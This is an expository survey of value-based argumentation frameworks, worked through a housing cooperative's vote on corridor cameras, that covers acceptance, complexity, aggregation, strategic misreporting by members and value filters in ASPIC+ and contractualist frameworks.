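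Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, let an audience leave some values unranked. They ask whether an argument is acceptable under every full ordering compatible with the preferences the audience does have. Suppose the cooperative's members agree that safety outranks privacy but can't agree on where affordability belongs. Three orderings are compatible with this, and all three support the revision with the grant, but only two do without it. If the grant is real, the members can agree on the revision without settling where affordability ranks. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) goes beyond a yes-or-no answer by defining degrees of satisfaction and agreement for value-based frameworks.

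This relative version of objective acceptance is the most defensible of these definitions for a norm revision. It requires members to say which priorities they share, and it leaves out orderings that none of them hold.

### How much computation the questions need

Bench-Capon and colleagues give an upper bound on the time needed to evaluate the arguments under one full ordering of values. The bound is proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks, so a computer could evaluate thousands of arguments almost instantly.

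Questions about all possible orderings are much harder to answer. Subjective acceptance is NP-complete and objective acceptance is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case of either problem. A single ordering can prove that an argument is subjectively acceptable, or that it isn't objectively acceptable, but finding that ordering may take a long search. There are k! orderings of k values, which is 6 for three values, about 3.6 million for ten, and about 1.3 trillion for fifteen. Kim and colleagues consider it impractical to check every ordering of ten values one at a time, although a modern computer could probably do it for a framework as small as the cooperative's.

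The search is easier for some frameworks. Kim and colleagues found a fast method for those in which at most two arguments share a value and the arguments split into two camps with no attacks inside either camp. Debates over a norm revision often have this structure, with one camp for the change and one against. The cooperative's four arguments do, since A and D never attack each other, and neither do B and C. But if three arguments can share a value, the problems are hard again, even when the attacks form a tree. They are also hard with only two arguments per value if attacks can occur within a camp.

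These results matter less than they seem to for a check on actual members. If twenty households each rank all the values, the cooperative needs at most twenty quick evaluations, however many values there are. The difficulty returns when members rank only some of the values, because each partial ranking can stand for a very large number of full ones. Comparing two groups with partial rankings can also be hard. One group may be able to accept an argument under some completion of its ranking, while the other can't accept it under any. Bench-Capon and colleagues show that detecting such a difference is at least as hard as the two acceptance problems, even when each group has ranked only a single pair of values.

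### Which values would endorse the revision

The test can also run in reverse, starting with the arguments people want to accept and looking for a ranking of values that supports them. This is useful partly because people often don't have a ranking ready. Bench-Capon and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle, who thinks people usually arrive at their preferences by reasoning about what to do, rather than holding them beforehand.

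Their algorithm takes a set of arguments and looks for an audience that would accept exactly that set. For the cooperative with the grant, the set to test is {A, D}.

1. If one argument in the set attacks another, the attacked one must have the higher-ranked value. A and D don't attack each other, so this adds no requirement.
2. The requirements so far must not contradict one another. Here there are none.
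3. For every argument outside the set, an argument inside must defeat it. Only A attacks B, so safety must outrank privacy. D attacks C, and fact already outranks affordability.

The only requirement is that safety outranks privacy. To endorse the revision, members don't need to think that safety matters more than money.

The algorithm is fast (its running time grows with the square of the number of arguments), but it finds one suitable audience, and there may be others. If it had used A to defeat C in step 3, it would have reported that safety must also outrank affordability, which is sufficient but not necessary for accepting {A, D}. The case against the revision shows the problem more clearly. Without the grant, a member accepts {B, C} if either privacy or affordability outranks safety. No single list of required preferences covers both possibilities, so the opponents may have quite different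 values.

The set also has to be complete. If the cooperative enters {A} alone, the algorithm reports failure, because D has no attackers and so belongs to every set an audience can accept. Some audience could still accept A as part of a larger set. The algorithm can be fast, even though deciding subjective acceptance is hard, because the user has already specified the whole set.

Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a procedure for people who have only part of a set of arguments in mind. It starts with arguments sorted into desired, optional and rejected, then adds optional arguments or value preferences as needed to defend the desired ones. Where it can, it adds an argument that requires no new preference, so that people commit to as little as possible.

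In the city example, the result can be unwelcome to someone who wants to defend the sustainability argument a. Its attacker b also concerns sustainability, so no ranking can block that attack, and only the economic argument d can defeat b. Economics must therefore outrank sustainability. But another economic argument, c, attacks d, and only the traffic argument f can defeat c, so traffic must outrank economics. The only audience that accepts a ranks sustainability last. A council couldn't consistently rely on a while giving sustainability a higher priority.

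The cooperative could also ask each member which attacks succeed, and then check whether any ranking of values would produce those answers. Sadowski and Chudziak have a test for this that runs in time proportional to the number of arguments plus attacks. A successful attack means that the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the target's, and a failed attack means that it ranks strictly lower. The answers are consistent unless these comparisons together require some value to rank below itself. For example, no ranking fits a member who thinks that neither A nor B defeats the other, because safety would have to rank both below and above privacy.

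This test can rule out many sets of answers. Sadowski and Chudziak generated frameworks with randomly placed attacks and chose at random whether each attack succeeded. In 54.9% of the frameworks with three arguments, some choice and ranking of values could explain which attacks succeeded, but this was true of only 4.1% of those with five. People don't judge objections at random, so these percentages don't predict how often real members would pass. But if a member's answers about five arguments all match one ranking, the cooperative has some evidence that the ranking describes them.

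Some reasonable positions don't match any ranking of values. *Choosing the Lens* constructs a set of four arguments in which two attack each other and every audience must accept at least one of those two, whatever values the arguments promote. An ordering can cancel attacks but can't remove an argument. In the cooperative, every full ordering leads to accepting A or B. A member who finds both irrelevant, perhaps because better locks would solve the problem, can't express that through a ranking and would need another argument added to the framework.

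### When an objection survives alongside the proposal

The results so far depend on mutual attacks. If the cooperative made these attacks one-way, as in the speed-camera model, B and C would attack A, A would attack nothing, and D would still attack C.

Under this version, a member who ranks safety above privacy accepts A, B and D. B's attack on A fails, and nothing attacks B. The member therefore accepts both an argument for adopting the revision and an argument for rejecting it. Every audience now accepts B, which makes the case for rejecting the revision objectively acceptable, but only because of how the modeller drew the attacks.

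This follows from the definition of defeat, because a failed attack disappears and the two arguments no longer conflict. Bench-Capon intended this. In his 2002 paper, a person who wants higher taxes for the sake of equality can accept that enterprise deserves a reward, but not at the expense of equality. Bench-Capon and colleagues express this attitude as "even though y, I will accept x". Accepting both arguments makes sense when they give reasons, since a member who supports the cameras can still regard the loss of privacy as a real drawback. But if the arguments are for opposing decisions, the cooperative can't act on both, because it can't adopt the revision and also reject it. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports experiments that compare such rules with how people judge arguments.

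Bench-Capon and colleagues deal with the problem by having people act only on "effective" arguments, meaning accepted arguments whose attacks all succeed. B's attack fails for the member who ranks safety above privacy, so B is accepted but not effective, and the member acts on A.

Amgoud argues in *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that ignoring attacks on stronger arguments can lead to unintended results, and proposes another way to account for strength. In *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, Amgoud and Vesic use preferences to repair the attack relation. Sadowski and Chudziak describe this kind of repair as reversing a failed attack instead of removing it. If B's attack on A fails because safety outranks privacy, A defeats B. But this method reverses every failed attack, even when the attacked argument gives no reason to doubt its attacker.

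The simplest solution for a norm revision is to keep the cooperative's original pattern, in which opposite decisions attack each other and attacks are one-way only when a reply challenges a premise. When an audience ranks the two values, exactly one direction of a mutual attack succeeds. In the cooperative's case, this leaves the verdict on A unchanged under all six orderings and removes B and C from the accepted set whenever A is in it. The losing objection is still worth recording because it shows what some members would give up.

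The drawback of mutual attacks is that when two arguments on opposite sides promote the same value, a mutual attack creates a cycle within that value, and a single answer is no longer guaranteed. For example, the argument that leaked recordings would help burglars attacks A on grounds of safety, which A also promotes. A one-way attack would defeat A under every ordering, but a mutual attack leaves a member who puts safety first with two preferred extensions, and the member needs evidence about burglaries to choose between them.

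## Reaching a verdict for a population that disagrees

The cooperative has to adopt or reject the camera revision for all its members, although they rank their values differently. Suppose the members fall into three equal groups. Argument D, that a grant covers the cost of the checks, changes one group's verdict.

| Group | Ordering, most important value first | Verdict without D | Verdict with D |
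|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, privacy, affordability | Adopt | Adopt |
| 2 | Privacy, affordability, safety | Reject | Reject |
| 3 | Affordability, safety, privacy | Reject | Adopt |

The cooperative can reach a single decision from this table by counting the verdicts. It can also combine the three orderings into a collective one and use that to evaluate the arguments. A third option is to combine the defeats by deciding, for each attack, whether enough members regard it as successful.

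### Three routes through the camera case

Counting gives a clear answer. The revision loses by two groups to one without the grant and wins by two to one with it.

Majority vote can't combine the groups' orderings into one. Groups 1 and 3 rank safety above privacy, groups 1 and 2 rank privacy above affordability, and groups 2 and 3 rank affordability above safety. These majority preferences form a cycle, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet paradox. The Borda rule, which here gives a value two points for each first place and one for each second place, produces a tie at three points each, so the decision would depend on how the cooperative breaks ties.

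Combining the defeats by majority vote does work.

| Attack | Groups for which it succeeds | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| A (safety) on B (privacy) | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| B on A | 2 | No |
| A on C (affordability) | 1 | No |
| C on A | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| D (fact) on C | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes |

These are the same defeats that group 3 recognises, so the cooperative reaches group 3's verdict. It rejects the revision without D and adopts it with D.

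This route works because B and C support the same decision and don't attack each other. The cooperative doesn't have to decide whether privacy outranks affordability, and without that comparison there is no cycle. If the cooperative were choosing among three norms, each backed by a different value, every argument would attack the other two. The majority's defeats would then form a cycle, and the cooperative couldn't accept any of the arguments. Even a choice between two options can produce a cycle if each side appeals to two values of its own.

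### When the routes disagree

Suppose group 2 cares less about money and ranks privacy first, safety second and affordability last. Without the grant it still rejects the revision, because the privacy argument is enough to defeat A, so the count remains two to one against. But groups 1 and 2 now rank safety above affordability, so a majority holds that A defeats C. Groups 1 and 3 still hold that A defeats B. Combining either the orderings or the defeats now leads the cooperative to adopt a revision that two of the three groups reject.

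This happens because the opponents object for different reasons, group 2 over privacy and group 3 over cost, and a majority overrules each objection separately. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, compare the choice between routes with the discursive dilemma, in which a group's majority views on the premises conflict with its majority view on the conclusion.

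Researchers disagree about whether to aggregate agents' arguments and attacks or only the conclusions they reach. *Collective argumentation* (Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday, 2017) surveys the debate. Coste-Marquis and colleagues call voting on accepted arguments naive because it discards the attacks that led each agent to its conclusions. They add that such a vote makes sense only if all the agents start with the same arguments. Delobelle and colleagues defend it for groups of experts because they consider each group's conclusions more important than the structure of its debate. Bodanza and colleagues found little other discussion of which approach is fairer or more rational.

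Counting members' verdicts is the better way to decide on a norm revision, because the cooperative wants to know whether the norm fits what its members value, and each member's verdict already takes all the objections into account. The defeats are still worth recording, since the losing side can't learn from a two-to-one count which objections were decisive.

### Limits on combining orderings and defeats

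Under a quota rule, a group recognises a defeat if at least a fixed share of its members do. Lisowski and colleagues prove that no quota rule guarantees that the group's defeats can be justified by some ordering of values, even when each member's own defeats can be. The camera case shows how quotas other than a majority can fail. If one group's support were enough, A and B would defeat each other, which can't happen under a full ordering. If all three groups had to agree, no attack among A, B and C would succeed, and the cooperative would accept arguments for both decisions.

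A more general result covers rules that include every defeat all the members recognise and decide whether each attack is a defeat solely by which members recognise it as one. If such a rule always produces defeats that an ordering can justify, it must be a dictatorship, which always follows the same member. The proof uses Arrow's theorem, which establishes the same thing for rules that combine orderings of three or more options. When three arguments with different values all attack one another, each set of defeats that an ordering can justify corresponds to exactly one ordering. A non-dictatorial rule for defeats that met these conditions would therefore give a non-dictatorial rule for orderings, which Arrow showed to be impossible.

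Combining the orderings first avoids this problem, provided the rule always produces an ordering. But the result can depend on preferences irrelevant to the dispute. In an example from Lisowski and colleagues, three experts debate a ban on diesel cars. Under the Borda rule, fairness outranks the environment, so the objection that artisans can't afford new cars defeats the argument for the ban. Suppose one expert then moves fairness below infrastructure, swapping the bottom two values on their list. No argument about one of these values attacks an argument about the other, so the expert sees the same defeats as before. But fairness loses a point and ties with the environment, and the tie-break favours the environment, so nothing defeats the argument for the ban any more.

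The paper proves that every rule for combining orderings has this weakness, except dictatorships and rules that sometimes override a unanimous preference. The weakness disappears when only two values are at stake, or when every pair of values has arguments that attack each other. The cooperative meets neither condition, because it has more than two values and no arguments for privacy and affordability attack each other. If group 1 swapped those two values in its ordering, it would see the same defeats, but the majority cycle would disappear.

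Lisowski and colleagues propose a compromise in which members report which attacks they think succeed, a rule fixed in advance selects one ordering to explain each report, and the group combines the selected orderings. An ordering then always justifies the result, and two members who report the same successful attacks have the same influence. The selection rule is still arbitrary, but the cooperative can at least choose it before anyone knows whom it will favour.

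### Agreements that survive aggregation

People who disagree about whether one argument attacks another may still accept the same argument. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, Chen and Endriss study which agreements are preserved when a rule combines the attacks that different people report.

The nomination rule includes an attack if at least one agent reports it. Under this rule, a set of arguments that is admissible for every agent is also admissible in the combined framework. If the combined framework contains an attack on the set, at least one agent reported that attack. The set counterattacks in that agent's framework, so the combined framework includes the counterattack too.

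The negative result concerns rules that decide each attack separately, include the attacks everyone reports and leave out those nobody reports. With four or more arguments, such a rule must be a dictatorship to guarantee that any single argument everyone accepts remains accepted.

Chen and Endriss leave value-based frameworks to future work, but a variant of the camera dispute shows that majority rule can fail to preserve a unanimous agreement in those frameworks too. Suppose the debate consists of the safety argument for cameras, a privacy objection that attacks it, and two replies that attack the objection. One reply is that neighbours ought to trust one another with recordings, and the other is that households should be free to decide what happens at their own door.

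| Group | Ordering, most important value first | Why it accepts the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust, privacy, safety, freedom | The reply about trust defeats the objection |
| 2 | Freedom, privacy, safety, trust | The reply about freedom defeats the objection |
| 3 | Safety, privacy, trust, freedom | The objection fails against safety |

Every group accepts the cameras, and none ranks privacy first. But two of the three groups rank privacy above safety, two rank it above trust, and two rank it above freedom. A majority vote therefore puts privacy first, whether the cooperative combines the groups' value orderings or their defeats. The objection then succeeds, both replies fail, and the cooperative would reject a revision that every group supports.

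Counting verdicts can't produce this result. The nomination rule also avoids it here and protects the existing agreement, because it includes both replies. But the rule doesn't resolve disagreement. In the original camera case, it would include both directions of every mutual attack, which would leave the cooperative without a verdict.

### Whether the disagreement is about values

So far we have assumed that members differ only in how they rank values. *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, by Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, offers a way to test that assumption. Each member reports which arguments defeat which. The reports are rationalisable if they could have come from a shared set of attacks, a shared assignment of values to arguments, and each member's own ranking of the values.

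An ordering can cancel an attack but can't create one, so the shared set must contain every attack that anybody reports. Suppose that set is known and each argument may have its own value. A member's report then has to pass three checks:

- It contains only attacks from the shared set.
- The attacks the member cancels don't form a cycle.
- The preferences behind the cancelled attacks don't together imply cancelling an attack that the member kept.

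Two reports can each make sense alone and still be incompatible. Suppose one member reports that x defeats y, y defeats z and z defeats x, while another recognises none of these defeats. The shared set of attacks must contain all three. For none of them to succeed, the second member would have to rank y's value above x's, z's above y's and x's above z's, which is impossible because the ranking would be circular.

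Extra assumptions make the test stricter. Suppose x attacks y and z, y attacks z, and one member reports cancelling only the attack from x on z. A member who ranks z's value above x's and leaves y's unranked can do this, but a member who has to rank all three values cannot. Y's value would have to be above x's, which cancels the attack from x on y, or below z's, which cancels the attack from y on z. The report also cannot be explained if the three arguments may have only two values between them.

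Airiau and colleagues find that the test is, in general, NP-complete when the number of values is limited. The test is much easier for the cooperative because it has already fixed the attacks and the values and can check one member at a time.

If the test fails, differences in how members rank values can't fully explain their disagreement. Airiau and colleagues suggest that members may connect the arguments with different values or interpret them differently, or that the model of their preferences may be wrong, for example because their priorities shift with context. It then makes no sense to combine the inferred orderings, and the cooperative needs to find out what people mean. For example, one neighbour may think a camera protects privacy because it deters people from looking through the post, and asking that neighbour to rank privacy against safety wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

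Passing the test is weaker evidence. A member who doubts that burglars notice cameras may dismiss A's attacks, just as someone who ranks safety last would. Their reports would look the same, although evidence about burglaries could change only the first person's mind.

### Degrees of agreement

A group can often act without full agreement, and *Disagree and Commit* measures how close its members are to agreement. An agent's satisfaction with a proposed set of arguments is the share of the arguments under discussion that the agent and the proposal either both include or both leave out. If the agent has several extensions, the measure uses the one most similar to the proposal.

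The degree of minimal agreement is the highest satisfaction that any proposal can guarantee to every agent. The degrees of mean and median agreement are the highest mean and median satisfaction that any proposal achieves. The figures for arguments A, B and C and the original three groups are as follows.

| Degree of agreement | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Mean | 2/3 | 7/9 |
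| Median | 1 | 1 |

The grant brings the groups closer, mainly because they all drop the argument about fees. The median is 1 in both cases even though one group loses each time. *Disagree and Commit* calls the median the measure least sensitive to outliers and the minimum the most sensitive, so a cooperative that relied on the median could overlook a dissatisfied third of its members.

A high degree of minimal agreement doesn't guarantee a usable decision either. With the grant, only two proposals give every group a satisfaction of 2/3. One accepts none of the three arguments and the other accepts both A and B, so the cooperative can't use either to decide whether to adopt the revision.

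The same paper measures a value's impact by recalculating the degree of agreement with that value removed. Without the grant, removing safety raises minimal agreement from 1/3 to 1. Nobody would then have a preference between A and its rivals, so every group could accept either A alone or B and C together. Safety is therefore the value that divides the groups, but full agreement here only means that they are all undecided between the same two options.

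### Favouring the majority or the worst-served

When members can express how strongly they prefer one value to another, the cooperative can look for a compromise between their preferences. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, do this with a method called ℓp-regression. Let Pᵢ(j, k) be a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly member i prefers value j to value k, where 0.5 means indifference. The method chooses collective preferences P(j, k) that minimise the sum, over all members and all pairs of values, of

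wᵢ |Pᵢ(j, k) − P(j, k)|ᵖ

where wᵢ is the member's weight. The parameter p determines how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, the result for each pair is the weighted median, which favours the majority. At p = 2 it is the weighted mean. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, so the method protects whoever is furthest from the result. Lera-Leri and colleagues combine the members' judgements of how well actions serve each value in the same way.

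They illustrate the method with survey data from 34 European countries, treating the share of people in each country who consider religion important as that country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness. With equal weights and p = 1, the collective preference for religiosity is 0.504, which is almost exactly indifferent. Weighting countries by population lowers it to 0.444, because several large countries favour permissiveness. At p = ∞ it is 0.580 with or without the population weights, the midpoint between the two most extreme countries, Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22. Protecting the worst-served members can therefore mean that the two most extreme members alone determine the result.

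The method doesn't remove the cycle in the camera case. If each group reports 1 for a value it prefers and 0 for one it doesn't, the collective preferences for safety over privacy, privacy over affordability and affordability over safety are all equal. They are 1 at p = 1 and 2/3 at p = 2, and stay above 0.5 for every finite p. At p = ∞ they are 0.5, so the cooperative is indifferent between all three values and A and B defeat each other again. The cycle remains because the method treats each pair of values separately. If members gave each value a single weight, averaging the weights would always rank the values, apart from ties.

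*Finding our common moral values* (2025) reports that only one method for aggregating value systems existed at the time, and argues that the choice of method should depend on the problem. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* adds an initial step to ℓp-regression that estimates each person's value system.

### Minorities

With the grant, group 2 loses whether the cooperative counts verdicts or combines defeats by majority. Raising p would give more weight to its position, but also to any other extreme position. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) questions the need for a single result, because a consensus across very different groups may not represent anyone, and some people may want to refuse it.

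Their method lets several agreements form. Each agent has a weight for every value, a set of judgements about how well each option serves each value, and a limit on how far an agreement may depart from those weights or judgements. The agents repeatedly adjust their positions towards those of similar agents, while their original views pull them back, most strongly on the values they care about most. Links break when two agents differ by more than either will tolerate. Each cluster that remains connected settles on a shared value system.

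Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 876 participants in a consultation about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The strictest limits they tried produced 45 groups, many with only one person. As they loosened the limits, the number of groups fell to eight, then three, then one. With eight groups, the option of making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first in one group and last in another.

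The agreements were closer to participants' own value systems than those from ℓp-regression. This is largely expected because smaller groups of similar people are easier to represent. In practice, though, a norm often has to apply to everyone in the same place. The paper suggests different policies for different parts of the municipality, and the cooperative could similarly let each staircase decide on cameras. But cameras can't be both banned and allowed in the same corridor, so separate agreements help only where people with similar values live near each other.

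A minority can also try to amend the proposal, for example by adding the requirement to mask everything beyond the owner's doorstep. Counting may be the wrong way to handle some objections, if one person has a complaint that no number of other people's preferences can outweigh.

### Misreporting and hidden arguments

Members who know how the cooperative combines their orderings may have a reason to lie about them. Suppose group 2 ranks privacy first, safety second and affordability last. Without the grant, majority voting on defeats leads the cooperative to adopt the revision, which group 2 opposes. If the group pretends to rank affordability above safety, a majority appears to hold that C defeats A, and the cooperative rejects the revision.

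*Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, 2018) studies this problem for rules that combine value orderings, assuming that each member cares only about whether the group accepts one decisive argument. Members can manipulate any rule that voters can manipulate in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that includes every non-dictatorial election rule that always picks one winner from three or more options and makes it possible for each option to win. Members can also manipulate some rules that voters can't, because whether one argument defeats another can depend on the order of values below the top one, while an election depends only on which option comes first.

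Lisowski offers two replies. The first is that under some rules, such as the single transferable vote, finding a successful lie is NP-hard, so manipulation may be impractical. This gives the cooperative little protection, because a member with three values can try all six orderings. The second is that nobody can manipulate the result if the decisive argument has the same status under every ordering, but in that case the group doesn't need to combine its orderings.

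Counting verdicts offers better protection against misreporting. If members care only about whether the revision passes, a false ordering either leaves a member's vote unchanged or moves it to the side the member opposes. The choice of p also matters, because at p = 1 the result is the median, which someone already on one side can't move by exaggerating, while at p = ∞ an extreme report can shift the result for everybody.

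None of these rules stops people from hiding arguments. Bodanza and colleagues describe Rahwan and Larson's result that agents who know of arguments the others have missed can influence the outcome by choosing which ones to reveal. If only one member of group 2 knew about the grant, that member could keep quiet and the revision would fail by two groups to one. Even if every member voted honestly, the cooperative would make a decision that most of them would have opposed had they known about the grant.

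## Using values to decide which reasons count

People may hide an argument to gain an advantage, but they may also refuse to make one because they find it unacceptable. A member of the cooperative may know that several break-ins began with a borrowed key, and still not want to argue from that fact because doing so would blame the neighbours. The value-based frameworks described so far can't represent this refusal, because they start from a shared set of finished arguments and use values only to determine which attacks succeed. Another approach uses values to determine which reasons a person will argue from.

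*Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* (2024) applies this idea to courts. Judges who hear the same case often disagree about the outcome, and those who agree on it may give different reasons. The paper explains both kinds of disagreement by the judges' values, which can affect which arguments judges can construct and which they accept.

### The parts of an argument

To filter reasons, a framework has to represent what is inside an argument. ASPIC+ does this, and *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. In ASPIC+, an argument starts from premises and applies rules to reach a conclusion (Modgil and Prakken, 2013, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*). Premises are either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its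 premises are true, while a defeasible rule only supports its conclusion.

Suppose a member starts from the ordinary premise that a neighbouring block had fewer break-ins after it installed cameras. One defeasible rule leads to the conclusion that cameras deter burglars, and another leads from there to adopting the revision. A critic can attack this argument in three ways:

- An undermining attack contradicts an ordinary premise. Police figures might show that the neighbouring block had as many break-ins as before.
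- A rebutting attack contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule. The privacy argument does this when it concludes that the cooperative should reject the revision.
- An undercutting attack challenges the step from premises to conclusion. If the neighbouring block also changed its locks that year, the drop in break-ins is no longer a good reason to credit the cameras, although they may still work.

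Preferences can block a rebuttal, and usually an undermining attack, if the part under attack is stronger than the attacker, but they can't block an undercut. Modgil and Prakken (2018) argue in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that an undercut already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference. A member who ranks safety first can therefore resist the privacy argument, but still has to answer the point about the locks.

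### The value filter

Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, begin with motivated reasoning, in which people with the same information build their case from the parts that suit their values. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek (2024), in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, turn this into a filter on premises and rules. It uses two functions, whose results are points on an ordered scale, such as 0 to 3:

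- ValProp(α, v, p) is the weight that agent α gives proposition p with respect to value v. A higher weight means that p serves the value better.
- ValLimit(α, v) is the lowest weight that α will accept for that value.

A proposition passes if its weight is at or above the agent's limit for every value:

PropBaseClean(α) = {p : for every value v, ValProp(α, v, p) is not less than ValLimit(α, v)}

An agent who is indifferent to a value can enter a question mark instead of a number, and the proposition then passes the test for that value. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) compare the limit to a coffee drinker's standards in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*. Someone with a low limit for taste drinks any cup, even a bad one that someone with a high limit would send back.

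In the cooperative, two residents might assess the proposition "neighbours keep corridor recordings for a week" like this.

| Resident | Privacy: weight and limit | Safety: weight and limit | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, limit 1 | 3, limit 2 | Yes |
| Second | 1, limit 2 | 3, limit 1 | No |

Both residents think the recordings would serve safety very well. But a high weight for one value can't make up for a low weight for another, so the second resident won't argue from the proposition.

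The method then works as follows:

1. For each agent, remove every ordinary premise that fails the filter, and add its negation as an ordinary premise.
2. Remove each defeasible rule if its premises, its conclusion or the rule itself fails. Axioms and strict rules stay.
3. Build the agent's arguments from what remains and find their grounded extension.
4. Take the intersection of these extensions. The arguments in it are collectively acceptable.

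The members don't have to reveal their weights or limits to one another. Wallner and colleagues think the method may also need less computation, because it doesn't use preferences between arguments.

Adding the negation in step 1 lets the agent argue against a premise that others use, but it treats an unacceptable proposition as a false one. Wallner and colleagues distinguish the two with the example of a person who admits that killing half of humanity would prevent overpopulation but still rejects the argument as illegitimate. Suppose the grant for the cooperative's checks came from a company that sells surveillance equipment, and a member found this offensive. If "a grant covers the checks" were an ordinary premise, the filter would replace it with its negation, and nothing in that member's own theory could attack the negation. Bench-Capon ranked fact above every other value to prevent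 this kind of wishful thinking. The cooperative can avoid it by entering established facts as axioms, which the filter doesn't change.

### Agreement without a shared reason

Members can accept the same conclusion for reasons they don't share. Wallner and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which we can apply to the cooperative. Suppose two members think the corridors need cameras, and someone objects that the front-door lock already keeps strangers out. One member replies that residents lend out their keys, but won't criticise the committee that bought the lock. The other doesn't want to blame the neighbours and replies that the committee bought a poor lock.

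Each member has an answer to the objection, so each accepts that the corridors need cameras. The intersection keeps this conclusion but drops both answers, because neither is in both extensions. Wallner and colleagues prove that the collectively acceptable arguments never attack one another but don't always form an admissible set, because they may not defend themselves against attack. The cooperative's members could all agree that the corridors need cameras and still have no common answer for a new resident who asks what is wrong with the lock.

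The intersection also gives every member a veto over every argument. Adding members can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If ten residents assess the recordings as the first resident does and one assesses them as the second does, no argument that relies on the recordings is collectively acceptable, even though the proposition fails by only one point, on one value, for one person. The argument for keeping the ban may fail in the same way if another resident has a high limit for safety. Neither decision would then have collective support, and the ban would presumably stay in force only because it is the existing rule.

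### Settling for good enough

Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is strict and connect their approach with satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of insisting on the best. In *Satisfaction in Negotiation by Structured Values and Propositions*, Wyner and Zurek (2025) develop a more flexible version. They arrange sets of values in a lattice, ordered by which sets contain which others, and associate each set with a set of propositions. Agents can then give up propositions linked to less important values in exchange for those linked to more important ones.

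Three values give eight possible sets, from the empty set to all three. The second resident could drop privacy and judge the recordings by safety and affordability alone, which might be enough for an agreement. Dropping privacy is reasonable if it matters least to this resident, but not if it matters most. As with the lock, two residents could then agree on a proposition while disagreeing about values.

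A resident with high limits for both privacy and safety might find both options unacceptable, the revision because of privacy and the ban because of safety. Morgan and Wyner (2026), in *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*, call it a moral conflict when no single action respects all of an agent's values. They add preferences that rank actions with respect to the agent's goal and discuss ways to resolve such conflicts.

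### Scanlon's test

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) argues that the intersection is often too cautious for moral questions. For example, a self-driving car might have to either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paintwork. The pedestrian has a very strong reason to want the car to swerve, and the owner has a weak reason against it. If each person's theory supports a different action, the intersection may support neither, even though the right choice is obvious. The paper's framework therefore compares the two people's reasons directly.

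Their method draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject as general rules of conduct. A person can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would impose a greater burden on somebody else.

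People object on their own behalf, so many small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one. In an example of Scanlon's, retold in Politika, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Helping him at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should help, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

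Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, contrasts this with the approach of the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who asks whether each person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a principle to having none. On that view, one person who cares nothing for those in need can block a duty to help them. Scanlon objects that this fails to respect the people who need help. The value filter has a similar weakness, because each agent's theory gives weight to other people's reasons only as far as that agent's values allow.

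Scanlon accepts that his alternative, comparing people's reasons directly, tends to make morality very demanding. He now sees "serious problems" in his original formulation, but he still defends the underlying idea that people should be able to justify their conduct to one another.

### How the contractualist framework works

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues adopt three restrictions that Scanlon places on reasons. A reason must be personal, meaning it concerns the interests of somebody affected. It must be individual, which excludes totals such as the whole block's losses from burglary. It must also be generic, meaning anyone in the same position could give it. "I don't want a neighbour to have a record of when I come home" meets all three restrictions.

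The framework creates a separate reason for each combination of a proposition, a value and a person, and compares the reason's weight with that person's limit for that value. A proposition can therefore fail on one value and still supply a reason on another. Unlike the weights in Wallner and colleagues' filter, these weights measure how strongly a proposition affects a value, for better or worse, so a serious loss of privacy gets a high weight and produces an objection.

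All the reasons that pass go into one shared theory. Each argument normally contains a single moral reason and concludes that the agent should or shouldn't perform the action. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend entering the relevant facts as axioms, which keeps factual disputes separate and lets the rules specify who is entitled to object. For example, a resident who isn't filmed can't object on behalf of one who is. The weight of the moral reason becomes the strength of the argument's last rule, and only this strength determines which rebuttals succeed.

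Their worked example concerns a home assistant that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. The assistant is now talking to the smoker's partner and has to decide whether to tell them. Every limit in the example is 2.

| Value | Smoker's weight | Partner's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason fails because 1 is below the limit. The smoker's autonomy reason passes but doesn't lead to an argument, because the rule about autonomy applies only to the person who would receive the information. In the two remaining arguments, the smoker's privacy supports silence with a strength of 3, and the partner's autonomy supports disclosure, because the information would help the partner make better choices, with a strength of 2. The arguments attack each other, but only the stronger attack succeeds, so the assistant doesn't disclose.

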